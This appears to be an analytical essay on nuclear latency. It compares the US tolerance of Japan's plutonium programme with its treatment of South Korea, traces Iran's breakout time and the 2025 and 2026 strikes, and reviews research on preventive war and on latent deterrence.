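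South Korea then promised in a 1992 declaration with North Korea to have no enrichment or reprocessing plants. North Korea broke the declaration, but Washington still held South Korea to it. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000, in one case to 77 percent, without telling the IAEA. When the United States and South Korea renewed their nuclear agreement in 2015, South Korea got joint research and a procedure for discussing low-level uranium enrichment, but no advance consent like Japan's.

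The American position shifted after Presidents Donald Trump and Lee Jae-myung met in October 2025. In a joint fact sheet the next month, the United States said it "supports the process that will lead to" civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, subject to the existing agreement and American law. It also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines and promised to work on ways to supply their fuel. Supporting a process toward enrichment falls short of the standing permission Japan has had since 1988.

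### Which explanations hold up

The comparison helps to separate explanations that all seem to fit Japan.

| Possible explanation | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance with the United States | Yes | Yes |
| Secret weapons programme | None known | Yes, in the 1970s |
| IAEA finding of wholly peaceful use | Since 2004 | Since 2008 |
| Public opinion | Strongly against the bomb | Mostly in favour of it |
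| Reprocessing plant when Washington objected | Built | On order |

The American alliance was probably a necessary condition, but it can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea was also an American ally. American protection reduced Japan's need for a bomb, and Japan's dependence on that protection and on American fuel gave Washington ways to punish a change of policy. Richard Samuels and James Schoff, in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* (2013), argued that Japan has long relied on the American guarantee while keeping the technical means to replace it. A foreign ministry planning paper from 1969 supports their argument. It recommended going without nuclear weapons for the time being while preserving the economic and technical potential to make them.

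Inspection doesn't explain the original decision either. Washington accepted Tokai 22 years before Japan had the Additional Protocol, and kept refusing consent to South Korea after the IAEA had cleared it. Good inspections have made it easier to keep tolerating Japan's capability, and any serious finding against Japan would have put American consent at risk.

The other two differences better explain why Washington stopped South Korea but tolerated Japan. South Korea had tried to build a bomb in secret, and its later experiments made officials in Washington more suspicious. Japan had only studied whether to build one. In the late 1960s, scholars working for the Japanese government concluded that the country could make a few plutonium bombs, but that doing so would alarm its neighbours and offer little security to such a densely populated country. The second difference was timing. Washington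 had to block a sale to stop South Korea, but to stop Japan it would have had to make an ally abandon a finished plant. Both differences favoured Japan, so it isn't possible to tell from the history which mattered more.

Domestic opposition helps explain why Japan has not built a bomb, but it is a weaker explanation for why other countries trusted Japan with plutonium. Llewelyn Hughes's *Why Japan Will Not Go Nuclear (Yet)* (2007) found that laws, institutions and public opinion all stood in the way, but that a determined government could overcome the formal barriers. Hughes thought the credibility of the American security guarantee would matter most. Jacques Hymans's *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* (2011) put more weight on the number of ministries, companies and local governments able to block a change in nuclear policy. A secret order to divert plutonium would have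 to get past many of them.

Hymans's argument also helps explain why Japan keeps reprocessing when it has more plutonium than it can use. The power companies have sent spent fuel to Rokkasho on the understanding that the plant will process it. A 1998 agreement requires the operator to remove the fuel if reprocessing proves impossible, and most of it would have to go back to the power stations. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) describes how little storage space the stations have left. In 2012 the government planned to phase out nuclear power, but it decided to continue reprocessing after the prefecture objected to ending it.

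Delay has also made the plant harder to abandon. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025) lists new safety rules and years of extra maintenance among the reasons for the plant's growing cost. A government that only wanted a route to a bomb could have chosen something far smaller and cheaper. But commercial motives and hedging can coexist, and a plant that Japan keeps for its power companies would preserve the option of building a bomb just as well.

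### The debate over the non-nuclear principles

In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. These three non-nuclear principles are government policy rather than law. Japanese law does restrict nuclear energy to peaceful purposes, but successive governments have held that the constitution doesn't forbid nuclear weapons if they are the minimum needed for self-defence.

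Japanese politicians are now discussing nuclear weapons more openly than they have for decades. In December 2025 a security adviser to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said he personally believed Japan should have them, and in July 2026 Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi called for an open debate about their role. *Japan ‘cannot avoid’ nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says* (Johnson, 2026) cites an April poll in which 75 percent wanted to keep the country's non-nuclear principles and 21 percent wanted to revise them.

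The government's proposal is narrower than the adviser's. According to *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026), a Jiji Press report, the government is considering keeping the three principles but adding an exception allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency. The exception would go into security documents due at the end of 2026. It has a precedent in March 2010, when Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada told parliament that a future government might have to let an American ship carrying nuclear weapons call at a Japanese port. That same month, an official panel found that Japan had tacitly accepted such visits during the Cold War.

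One reason for reopening the question is that the United States expects to deploy a nuclear-armed cruise missile at sea after 2032. Submarines carrying it could visit the American base at Yokosuka, according to a report in the newspaper *Mainichi* relayed by Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026). The governing coalition is also discussing nuclear-powered submarines for Japan's navy. Xinhua's *Japan's ruling coalition to discuss year-end security policy revision* (2026) reports that opponents at a Tokyo symposium warned that such submarines could weaken the non-proliferation system.

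Letting in American nuclear weapons would not shorten the time Japan needs to build its own. The proposal suggests that the government still prefers a stronger American guarantee to a Japanese bomb, much as Samuels and Schoff would expect, but it may weaken trust in Japan. Officials are also considering deleting a reference to the non-nuclear principles from Japan's arms-export rules. Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026) relays a warning in the *Asahi Shimbun* that this could make Japan appear to take the principles lightly.

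### Who vouched for Japan, and who never agreed

China has never accepted that American approval settles the matter. In 2015 its disarmament ambassador told a UN committee that Japan had enough sensitive material for more than 1,000 warheads, which is consistent with the amount of plutonium held in Japan. *Takaichi's claim on nuclear policy wording* (Sun, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes a Chinese expert who saw the talk of rewording the policy as an attempt to dismantle Japan's postwar restrictions. China has its own reasons for raising the issue, and the Cabinet Office's comparison of national plutonium stocks lists China's as unreported.

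North Korea has also cited Japan's plutonium as a threat. When Japan's parliament added "national security" to the aims of its atomic energy law in 2012, South Korean newspapers saw a possible step towards a bomb. South Korean politicians also point to Japan when they ask for enrichment and reprocessing of their own, so Japan's exemption has made it harder for the United States to refuse others.

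The United States could vouch for Japan because it had influence over Japan's defence and fuel supply, and the IAEA could verify much of what Japan declared. In return, Japan accepted inspections, kept its plutonium mixed with uranium and promised to cap its stock. In 2016 it also finished sending the United States more than 500 kg of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, some of it weapons-grade, from a research facility. These concessions made secret diversion harder but left Japan with its plants and enough plutonium for over a thousand bombs. Iran, which had no great power willing and able to vouch for it in Washington, faced demands to reduce its nuclear capability.

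Japan's experience suggests that a powerful sponsor can make up for a party's very short breakout time, provided that the sponsor has something to withhold and inspectors can do their work. Countries that distrust the sponsor have much less reason to be satisfied. China had no part in the bargains of 1977, 1988 or 2018 and could not suspend Japan's permission, so it has had to judge Japan by what it could build and what Japanese politicians say.

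## What happened when Iran's breakout time fell to weeks

Iran had no sponsor like Japan's, and it lost its working agreement with Washington when President Trump took the United States out of the JCPOA on 8 May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. *The Step-by-Step Unravelling of the Iran Nuclear Deal* (Mairson, 2019) describes this "maximum pressure" campaign as an attempt to make Iran negotiate a broader agreement. Iran kept to the main limits for about a year and then exceeded them in steps, partly to gain bargaining power. By 2022 its breakout time was about a week. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025 and went to war with it in February 2026.

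### From a year to a week

The stock figures below come from the IAEA's reports. Most of the breakout times are American officials' estimates.

| Date | Highest enrichment | Uranium at 60% | Inspectors' access | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 3.67% | None | Everything the deal provided | About a year |
| June 2020 | 4.5% | None | Unchanged | 3–6 months |
| March 2022 | 60% | 33 kg | Declared nuclear sites, but no centrifuge workshops and no Additional Protocol | As little as a week |
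| March 2023 | 60% | 88 kg | The same, with fewer cameras | 10–15 days |
| May–June 2025 | 60% | 441 kg | The same | "Probably less than one week" |

Iran passed the deal's 300 kg limit on its stock of enriched uranium on 1 July 2019, according to USIP's *Timeline*, and began enriching above the 3.67 percent ceiling later that month. In December 2020 it adopted a law ordering a much larger programme. It began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent in April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

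Inspectors' access shrank in the same months. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and Modified Code 3.1, the rule requiring early notice of new plants. It also shut inspectors out of the workshops where it made and assembled centrifuges. They could still visit the declared enrichment plants and count the uranium there, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was building.

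Iran's stock of enriched uranium shortened its breakout time more than its number of centrifuges did. Starting from 60 percent enriched uranium, even the 5,060 old centrifuges that the deal allowed could have produced enough for a bomb in nine days. Iran had also learned to run better centrifuges, and American officials said that because of this, returning to the deal's limits would have restored a breakout time of less than a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports this judgement along with the estimates for 2022 and 2025.

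Once Iran's breakout time had fallen to a week or two, it was a poor measure of how much the programme was still growing. Between March 2022 and June 2025 the estimate barely changed, while the stock of 60 percent uranium grew thirteenfold. eNCA's *Iran plans to 'significantly increase' enriched uranium production* reported that Iran changed how it ran Fordow in December 2024, and that the IAEA expected this to raise output of 60 percent uranium from 4.7 kg a month to more than 34 kg. At about 42 kg per bomb, Iran would have gone from producing one bomb's worth every nine months to one every five or six weeks.

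A speaker in RUSI's *US and Israel said Iran's nuclear weapons research was a reason* (2026) recalled an estimate that Iran could have produced material for about five weapons in under a week. That would take an enrichment capacity of roughly 32,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, more than six times what the deal allowed. Material for five weapons in a week is a very different problem for other governments than material for one, but both count as a breakout time of a week or less.

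The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, out of a total enriched stock of 9,875 kg. The 440.9 kg contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. This is why people often say that Iran had enough material for ten weapons if it enriched it further.

None of this shows that Iran had decided to build a bomb. Murphy (2026), in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, reports that the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny*, writes that the agency and Western governments believe Iran ran such a programme until 2003. But no other country has enriched uranium to 60 percent without also making nuclear weapons, and the United States and its European allies saw no civilian reason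 for it. The evidence fits hedging better than either a purely civilian programme or a rush to build a bomb.

### Two attacks in nine months

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing since 2019 to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The finding was not about Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States struck three sites on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later.

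The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September on a procedure for resuming inspections, but Iran never carried it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Inspectors did return to most of the undamaged sites over the following months.

UN sanctions returned on 28 September 2025, a month after Britain, France and Germany started the deal's "snapback" procedure. The procedure restores the old resolutions after 30 days unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted, so no permanent member can veto their return. The restored resolutions are stricter than the deal because they require Iran to suspend all enrichment. Iran calls them void. In November, the IAEA's board demanded a full account of the uranium, and Iran then formally ended the Cairo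 agreement.

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, advising on verification. The agency's report of 27 February, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), mentioned technical discussions expected in Vienna the following week. On 28 February Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities. CFR's *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities* reports that their stated aim was to destroy Iran's nuclear and missile capabilities. The strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz.

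A ceasefire followed on 8 April, and on 18 June the two governments signed a memorandum on ending the war. It gave them 60 days to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions, and they missed the 17 August deadline.

### Where things stood in December 2026

The US-Iran talks had stalled over Iran's enriched uranium, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Trump had insisted that Iran give up the uranium. Iran's security chief ruled out sending it abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Vice President JD Vance also wanted a "meaningful" cut in enrichment capacity. But Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026) reported that Iran's foreign ministry said in mid-November it did not plan to suspend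 or reduce enrichment to get a deal.

In early December, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that Iran had never abandoned negotiation and would talk if Washington showed that it was sincere (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026). On 7 December, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had not authorised nuclear talks with the United States. He also said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country and that Iran was not considering access to the bombed sites (Xinhua, *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader*, 2026).

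The IAEA still has not seen the fourth enrichment plant. In its November report, described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency says it does not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan.

### What the bombs destroyed and what inspectors lost

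Before June 2025 Iran had three enrichment plants known to be working. The strikes destroyed the above-ground plant at Natanz and at least badly damaged the underground plants at Natanz and Fordow. They also hit the unfinished reactor at Arak and plants at Isfahan that processed uranium and made fuel. As of October 2026, not even Israel alleged that Iran was enriching uranium.

The 2026 war added little to this. The IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant. Its first assessment after three months of war was almost the same as its assessment from the day before the war began, according to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026).

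Much of the highly enriched uranium probably survived. Grossi said in March 2026 that a bit more than 200 kg of the 60 percent enriched uranium was still in the Isfahan tunnels, enough for nearly five bombs after further enrichment, and that some was at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security put 265 to 287 kg at Isfahan and up to 80 kg at Fordow, according to ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). The uranium is stored as a gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which a crew could move without heavy equipment if it could reach them. Observers disagree about how easy they would be to reach. Murphy says the tunnels appear largely unscathed, while the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* calls them heavily damaged.

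Iran would need only a small plant to enrich its 60 percent uranium to weapons grade. About 400 IR-2m centrifuges could produce enough for one bomb in a month, if they ran perfectly. Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges it has left, partly because of the bombing and partly because Iran had kept inspectors out of the workshops for more than four years before it.

American intelligence agencies estimated after the 2025 strikes that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, and kept the same estimate after the 2026 campaign, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran's Nuclear Timeline Unchanged After Strikes*. This estimate includes building the device, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier breakout time of a week. A fairer comparison is the 2023 estimate by General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, that Iran would need 10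 to 15 days to produce the material and several months to build the weapon. By those figures, the strikes set Iran back by months rather than years, although the two estimates may rest on different assumptions.

The loss of information is easier to establish. Until the bombing began, inspectors had access to every declared enrichment plant then operating, and they had verified all but 8 kg of the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency could give no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. By December 2026, the agency had gone almost 18 months without checking the highly enriched uranium, which it normally checks every month.

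Inspectors call this a loss of "continuity of knowledge", and renewed access would only partly repair it. They normally rely on an unbroken chain of seals, camera footage and accounting records. If they now went into the tunnels and found 400 kg, they would have to establish whether the missing 41 kg, about enough for one bomb, was under rubble, had leaked out or was in a hidden plant.

Iran and the IAEA each have a case in their dispute over access. Iran argues that normal inspections are untenable while it faces attack, and it objects that the IAEA never condemned the strikes. The agency replies that a state can't suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The agency got one inspection after the war started, at the Bushehr power plant in early June 2026. That month, the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) described the overall situation as a near-total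 loss of monitoring.

Earlier attacks offer mixed evidence about what comes next. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor pushed Iraq into a larger, secret weapons programme. But Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. Iran is more like Iraq than Syria, because it has trained its own engineers and kept much of its material.

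### Why a state attacks instead of accepting a promise

Political scientists explain preventive attacks as a commitment problem. Suppose a state expects to keep 70 percent of what it and a rival are disputing, as long as the rival has no bomb. Attacking now would preserve that share, but the state would suffer losses equivalent to 15 points, leaving it with 55. If the rival gets a bomb, the state expects to keep only 40. The rival could promise never to push the state below 60, which would leave both better off than a war. But once the rival has the bomb, nothing forces it to keep that promise, so the state may attack anyway.

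The decision also depends on how likely the rival is to get a bomb. If that probability is q, a state that waits can expect 70 − 30q points. Attacking leaves it with 55, so attacking is better only when q is above one half. If an attack would lose the state 5 points instead of 15, attacking is better once q is above one sixth. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a state may attack because war has become less damaging to it, even if its rival is no closer to a bomb.

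A long breakout time makes it safer for a government to wait until it sees a rival start to break out. If breakout takes a week, the government has to act on a guess about what the rival intends, or risk being too late.

Debs and Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), argue that uncertainty leads to war in these cases. If rivals could see a state arming, and stopping it were worth a war, the state would expect an attack and would not start. When rivals can't see clearly, the state may hope to arm unnoticed, and rivals may attack a state that isn't arming, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Bas and Coe, in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), add time to the model. A rival with imperfect intelligence can wait while a programme seems far from success, and has more reason to attack as the programme seems to get close.

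Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) found that between 1941 and 2000, states were more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, if the two countries had fought before, if the target was highly autocratic and if their foreign policies were very different. Israel and Iran meet all three conditions, while the United States and Japan in recent decades meet none, which helps explain why Washington tolerated tonnes of Japanese plutonium.

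### Did short breakout time cause the war?

Israel and the United States said in June 2025 that Iran was getting too close to being able to make a weapon, and Trump named preventing one as a main aim of the 2026 war. Breakout time alone doesn't explain the timing, because Iran had been within about two weeks of a bomb's worth of material since 2022, and nobody bombed its enrichment plants for three years. Its growing stock of enriched uranium is a more likely explanation, because by 2025 a breakout could have produced several bombs before anyone responded.

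Many experts also thought the danger was less immediate than the two governments suggested. Jeffrey Lewis told Scientific American that there was no evidence Iran was close to a nuclear weapon. The speaker in the RUSI discussion stressed that Iran had apparently not made the political decision to build one. These are strong objections to the claim that a bomb was imminent, but they count less against a preventive motive, since a government that fears a week-long breakout may not want to wait for that decision.

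Another explanation starts with the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal. Iran had no uranium enriched to 60 percent while the deal was working, and the deal would have banned it until 2031. Some limits on centrifuges were due to expire in January 2026, so breakout time would have started to shrink anyway, but from about a year instead of a week.

FDD's *Exploiting America's Declining Pressure* (2024), from a think tank critical of the deal, ties Iran's escalation to weaker American pressure. Iran took its biggest steps, enriching uranium to 20 and then 60 percent, after Joe Biden won the 2020 election on a promise to return to the deal. But Iran first broke the deal's limits in 2019, and its breakout time had already fallen to between three and six months under maximum pressure. It seems more likely that Biden's approach failed to reverse the escalation than that it started it.

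Regional war best explains the timing of Israel's attack on Iran. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed partly to deter an attack on itself. Israel and Iran struck each other directly in 2024, and Israel damaged Iran's air defences. Attacking Iran had therefore become much less dangerous for Israel, and Trump's return to office made American help more likely.

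Leaders still had to decide whether to attack. Rachel Whitlark's *All Options on the Table* (2021) argues that leaders facing the same programme differ over preventive war because they take office with different beliefs about proliferation. Biden lived with a breakout time of a week or two, while Trump joined an attack on the programme. The 2025 and 2026 attacks also interrupted diplomacy. In 2025, American and Iranian negotiators had another round planned for 15 June. This could mean the attackers did not trust any promise Iran might make, or that they wanted things a nuclear deal would not have given them. The stated aim of destroying Iran's missiles supports the second explanation for the 2026 attack.

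The 2026 war is also the harder one to blame on a short breakout time. Iran's known enrichment plants were out of action, and Iranian officials said that enrichment had stopped. The first attack had set back Iran's ability to enrich, but it had also increased uncertainty by ending the inspections that could have shown whether a second was necessary. Three weeks before the second attack, the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, but the agency had no way to find out what the vehicles were doing. Debs and Monteiro's argument fits this situation well, though we can't tell from it how much the uncertainty mattered compared with the attackers' other aims.

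## Whether an unbuilt weapon deters

Iran's ability to build a bomb did not protect it from attack in 2025 or 2026, although some of its leaders had expected it to. Former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said in 2005 that attacking Iran would be "foolhardy" once it had mastered the nuclear fuel cycle. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said in 2004 that a smart country would develop the capability to build a weapon and stop there. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann quotes both men in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (2025).

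Other governments had made such threats much earlier. In March 1977 General Ivan Kukoč of Yugoslavia, which had a small reprocessing plant near Belgrade, warned that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He added that whether it had to do so "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". This episode opens *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of Fuhrmann's *Influence without Arms* (2024).

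### Plans for deterrence without assembled weapons

In his 1984 book *The Abolition*, the American writer Jonathan Schell turned the idea into a disarmament plan he called weaponless deterrence. Nuclear powers would dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. An aggressor would still face nuclear retaliation after a delay, and nobody could start a nuclear war by accident because no weapon would be ready to fire.

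George Perkovich, an American analyst, applied similar reasoning to India and Pakistan in a 1993 article in *Foreign Policy*. Each could build weapons quickly and knew the other could too. Perkovich thought outsiders had little chance of making them give up this ability and should concentrate on keeping them from assembling and deploying weapons. He called the result non-weaponised deterrence.

Jasjit Singh, a retired Indian air force officer who ran a defence institute in New Delhi, wanted India to be more prepared than that. Under his "recessed deterrence", India would deploy no weapons but could field a usable arsenal within a set time. It would need aircraft or missiles, trained crews and plans, as well as bomb material.

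In 1995 Michael Mazarr proposed "virtual nuclear arsenals", an arrangement that would ban assembled weapons but let the existing nuclear powers keep the parts. He saw great promise in the idea, but conceded two years later that nobody had worked it out well enough to make a final case for it.

These proposals differ widely in how much work rebuilding would take. A government that has kept only its factories might need months, while one with finished parts in storage might need days.

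### Why equal rebuilding times matter

One government might secretly rebuild before the others. Schell's answer was that its rivals would rebuild too, so it would gain very little. Suppose the cheating state needs C days to rebuild, its rival needs R days, and the rival discovers the cheating after D days. The cheating state then has a nuclear monopoly for

D + R − C days

If two rival states each need 90 days to build a weapon, and one starts secretly but is discovered after 10 days, it will have a monopoly for 10 days before its rival can finish a weapon too. The cheating state would have to achieve something decisive in that time, and would face an armed rival afterwards. Better inspections would shorten the monopoly.

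The argument fails if one state can rebuild in 30 days and the other needs 180. If the faster state cheats and the slower one notices after 10 days, the faster state's monopoly lasts 10 + 180 − 30 = 160 days. Immediate detection by inspectors would shorten this only to 150 days. If the slower state cheats, the faster one can also notice after 10 days and still finish 140 days ahead. The threat to rebuild therefore restrains only the slower state, which can protect itself only by starting months before its rival, and so breaking the agreement first.

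The formula also assumes that the rival can finish building its own weapons. A state with the only nuclear weapons could bomb the rival's factories or threaten to use its weapons unless work stopped, and its monopoly might then last indefinitely.

In a 1962 essay on disarmament, the economist Thomas Schelling warned that a government might start a preventive war if it thought its opponent was about to rush to rearm. He returned to the problem in *Daedalus* in 2009, describing a world in which a dozen countries had plans to rebuild their weapons at short notice and to strike one another's nuclear facilities. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote. Kenneth Waltz, who thought nuclear weapons generally kept the peace, also expected disarmed states to race to rearm.

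Schelling's objection applies even if rebuilding times are equal. In a crisis, a 10-day monopoly may look long enough to win a war, and each government knows that the other may think so. The danger is smaller if a short head start is worth little, for example because both states have many dispersed plants that an attacker could not destroy in time. Schell's plan would still leave more time to prevent a catastrophe. Governments with missiles on alert can destroy each other by mistake in under an hour, whereas diplomats would have days or weeks to stop a race to rearm.

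### India and Pakistan before 1998

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, called it peaceful and did not test again for 24 years. Pakistan had started a weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war to India, but could not build a bomb until the 1980s. For about a decade, India could have armed much faster than Pakistan. Indian officials reportedly considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the early 1980s, but India never did. Pakistan responded to India's lead by trying harder to build its own bomb.

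By the late 1980s, India and Pakistan were both at or past the nuclear threshold. Analysts often cite two crises from this period as evidence that unassembled weapons can deter. In the winter of 1986–87, an Indian military exercise called Brasstacks brought hundreds of thousands of troops close to the border. The Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan told an Indian journalist in January that Pakistan had the bomb, but the interview appeared only in March, after the two governments had agreed to start pulling back, so his claim is unlikely to have ended the crisis.

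The 1990 crisis over Kashmir is better evidence. The political scientist Devin Hagerty concluded that India and Pakistan held back partly because each believed the other could quickly assemble nuclear weapons. But American diplomats who had served in the two capitals later doubted that war had been close, in which case there may have been little to deter.

It is also doubtful that these weapons were unbuilt. India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, had approved work on deliverable bombs by 1989. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush stopped certifying to Congress that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and in 1992 Pakistan's foreign secretary said publicly that it had the components for one. The crisis of 1990 is therefore better evidence about Singh's and Mazarr's proposals, in which most of the work of building a weapon is already done, than about Schell's proposal to rely on factories.

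India and Pakistan fought no full-scale war between 1971 and 1998, but Pakistan couldn't build a bomb for more than the first decade of that period, so nuclear latency can't explain all of it. Latency also didn't stop smaller conflicts. Pakistan supported an insurgency in Indian-ruled Kashmir from 1989, and its nuclear capability may have made that safer by discouraging India from invading in response.

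The two governments did reduce one of the dangers Schelling described. In December 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them every January. The promise would be hard to enforce in a war, but it made a surprise attack on the other side's facilities a clear breach of the agreement.

India ended the arrangement by testing on 11 May 1998, and Pakistan tested 17 days later. India's reasons went well beyond Pakistan. China had been a nuclear power since 1964, a new test-ban treaty was increasing the pressure on India to give up testing for good, and the party that took office in March had promised to add nuclear weapons to India's forces. Any arrangement between two rivals has this weakness, because one of them may arm against a third country. Even after both had tested, India and Pakistan fought a limited war in 1999, when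 Pakistan sent troops across the line dividing Kashmir at Kargil.

### How an unbuilt bomb could deter

Fuhrmann distinguishes three kinds of latent deterrence. In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to build nuclear weapons, but not to use them, if a rival does something it opposes. In 1961, for example, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said that Egypt would obtain atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. In deterrence by delayed attack, the state threatens to build a bomb during a war and then use it. In deterrence by doubt, rivals hold back because the state may already have a bomb.

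The delay makes all of these weaker than ordinary nuclear deterrence. An attacker may not foresee that a non-nuclear opponent could build a bomb. It may also expect to win, or to destroy the nuclear programme, before the opponent can finish one. Leaders also tend to care less about harm that comes later, especially if a successor will have to deal with it. This last problem matters less for delayed attack, since losing a city would be disastrous even a year into a war.

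Carrying out the threat would also hurt the state that made it. A country that builds a bomb can face sanctions and lose its allies, so rivals are unlikely to believe that it would do so over a minor dispute. For example, when Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, nobody would have expected Japan to build a bomb in response.

Fuhrmann expects latent deterrence to work best for a state that can enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, has a great deal at stake, and can convince others that it won't build a bomb unless they provoke it. He calls a programme that meets the last condition "restrained". A programme is unrestrained if leaders have decided to develop the bomb, have made it a national priority with broad domestic support, and don't intend to turn back.

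Restraint helps a state deter a rival because a threat works only if the rival can avoid the punishment. If Egypt had been certain to build a bomb anyway, Nasser's threat would have given Israel no reason to hold back. But restraint weakens the kind of deterrence that relies on doubt, because rivals who are convinced that a state has no bomb won't fear that it has one.

### What the statistics show

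In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark (2017) compared states that had enrichment or reprocessing plants with states that did not, across a range of military disputes and negotiations. They reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Latent states were no less likely to be the targets of violent disputes, and they were more likely to face American sanctions. Fuhrmann and Tkach had earlier found signs that latent states were targeted less often, so the result depends partly on the research design and on which disputes researchers count.

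For his book, Fuhrmann looked at what changed after a state became latent, and separated restrained programmes from unrestrained ones. The book's statistical chapter, *Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann 2024), examines fatal military disputes, international crises, foreign policy preferences and deployments of American troops. He has described the test of foreign policy preferences in the most detail. It covers pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010 and uses their votes at the United Nations to measure how closely their policies agree.

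The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes in two groups. Suppose the agreement score between two rivals rises from 50 to 56 after one of them becomes latent, while the score of similar pairs in which neither becomes latent rises from 50 to 51. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, or 5 points, which is 10 percent of the starting score. Fuhrmann also matched or weighted the pairs to make the two groups more alike.

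Fuhrmann (2024) reported in a December talk that agreement between rivals improved by 8 to 12 percent when the newly latent state had a restrained programme, and that the improvement lasted at least six years. When the programme was unrestrained, agreement worsened by 10 to 32 percent. States with restrained programmes also experienced fewer crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. American allies eventually hosted more American troops. Unrestrained programmes deterred conflict less reliably and carried a significant risk of preventive attack.

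The two sets of findings may be compatible. If restrained programmes improved some outcome by 10 percent and unrestrained ones worsened it by 20 percent, a sample with two restrained programmes for every unrestrained one would show no average effect. Mehta and Whitlark's overall comparison could therefore miss a benefit to some latent states. This is only a possible explanation, because the studies also measured different outcomes. Voting more like a rival at the UN is a sign of influence or better relations, but it is weak evidence of whether the rival would have attacked.

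Selection could explain part of either result, because states don't acquire these plants at random. Whitlark and Mehta found that alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity generally push states towards latency, while energy needs do not. An alliance might protect a latent state even if its plants deter nobody, which would make latency look more useful than it is. A long rivalry would make latency look less useful than it is, because rivals get into more disputes anyway.

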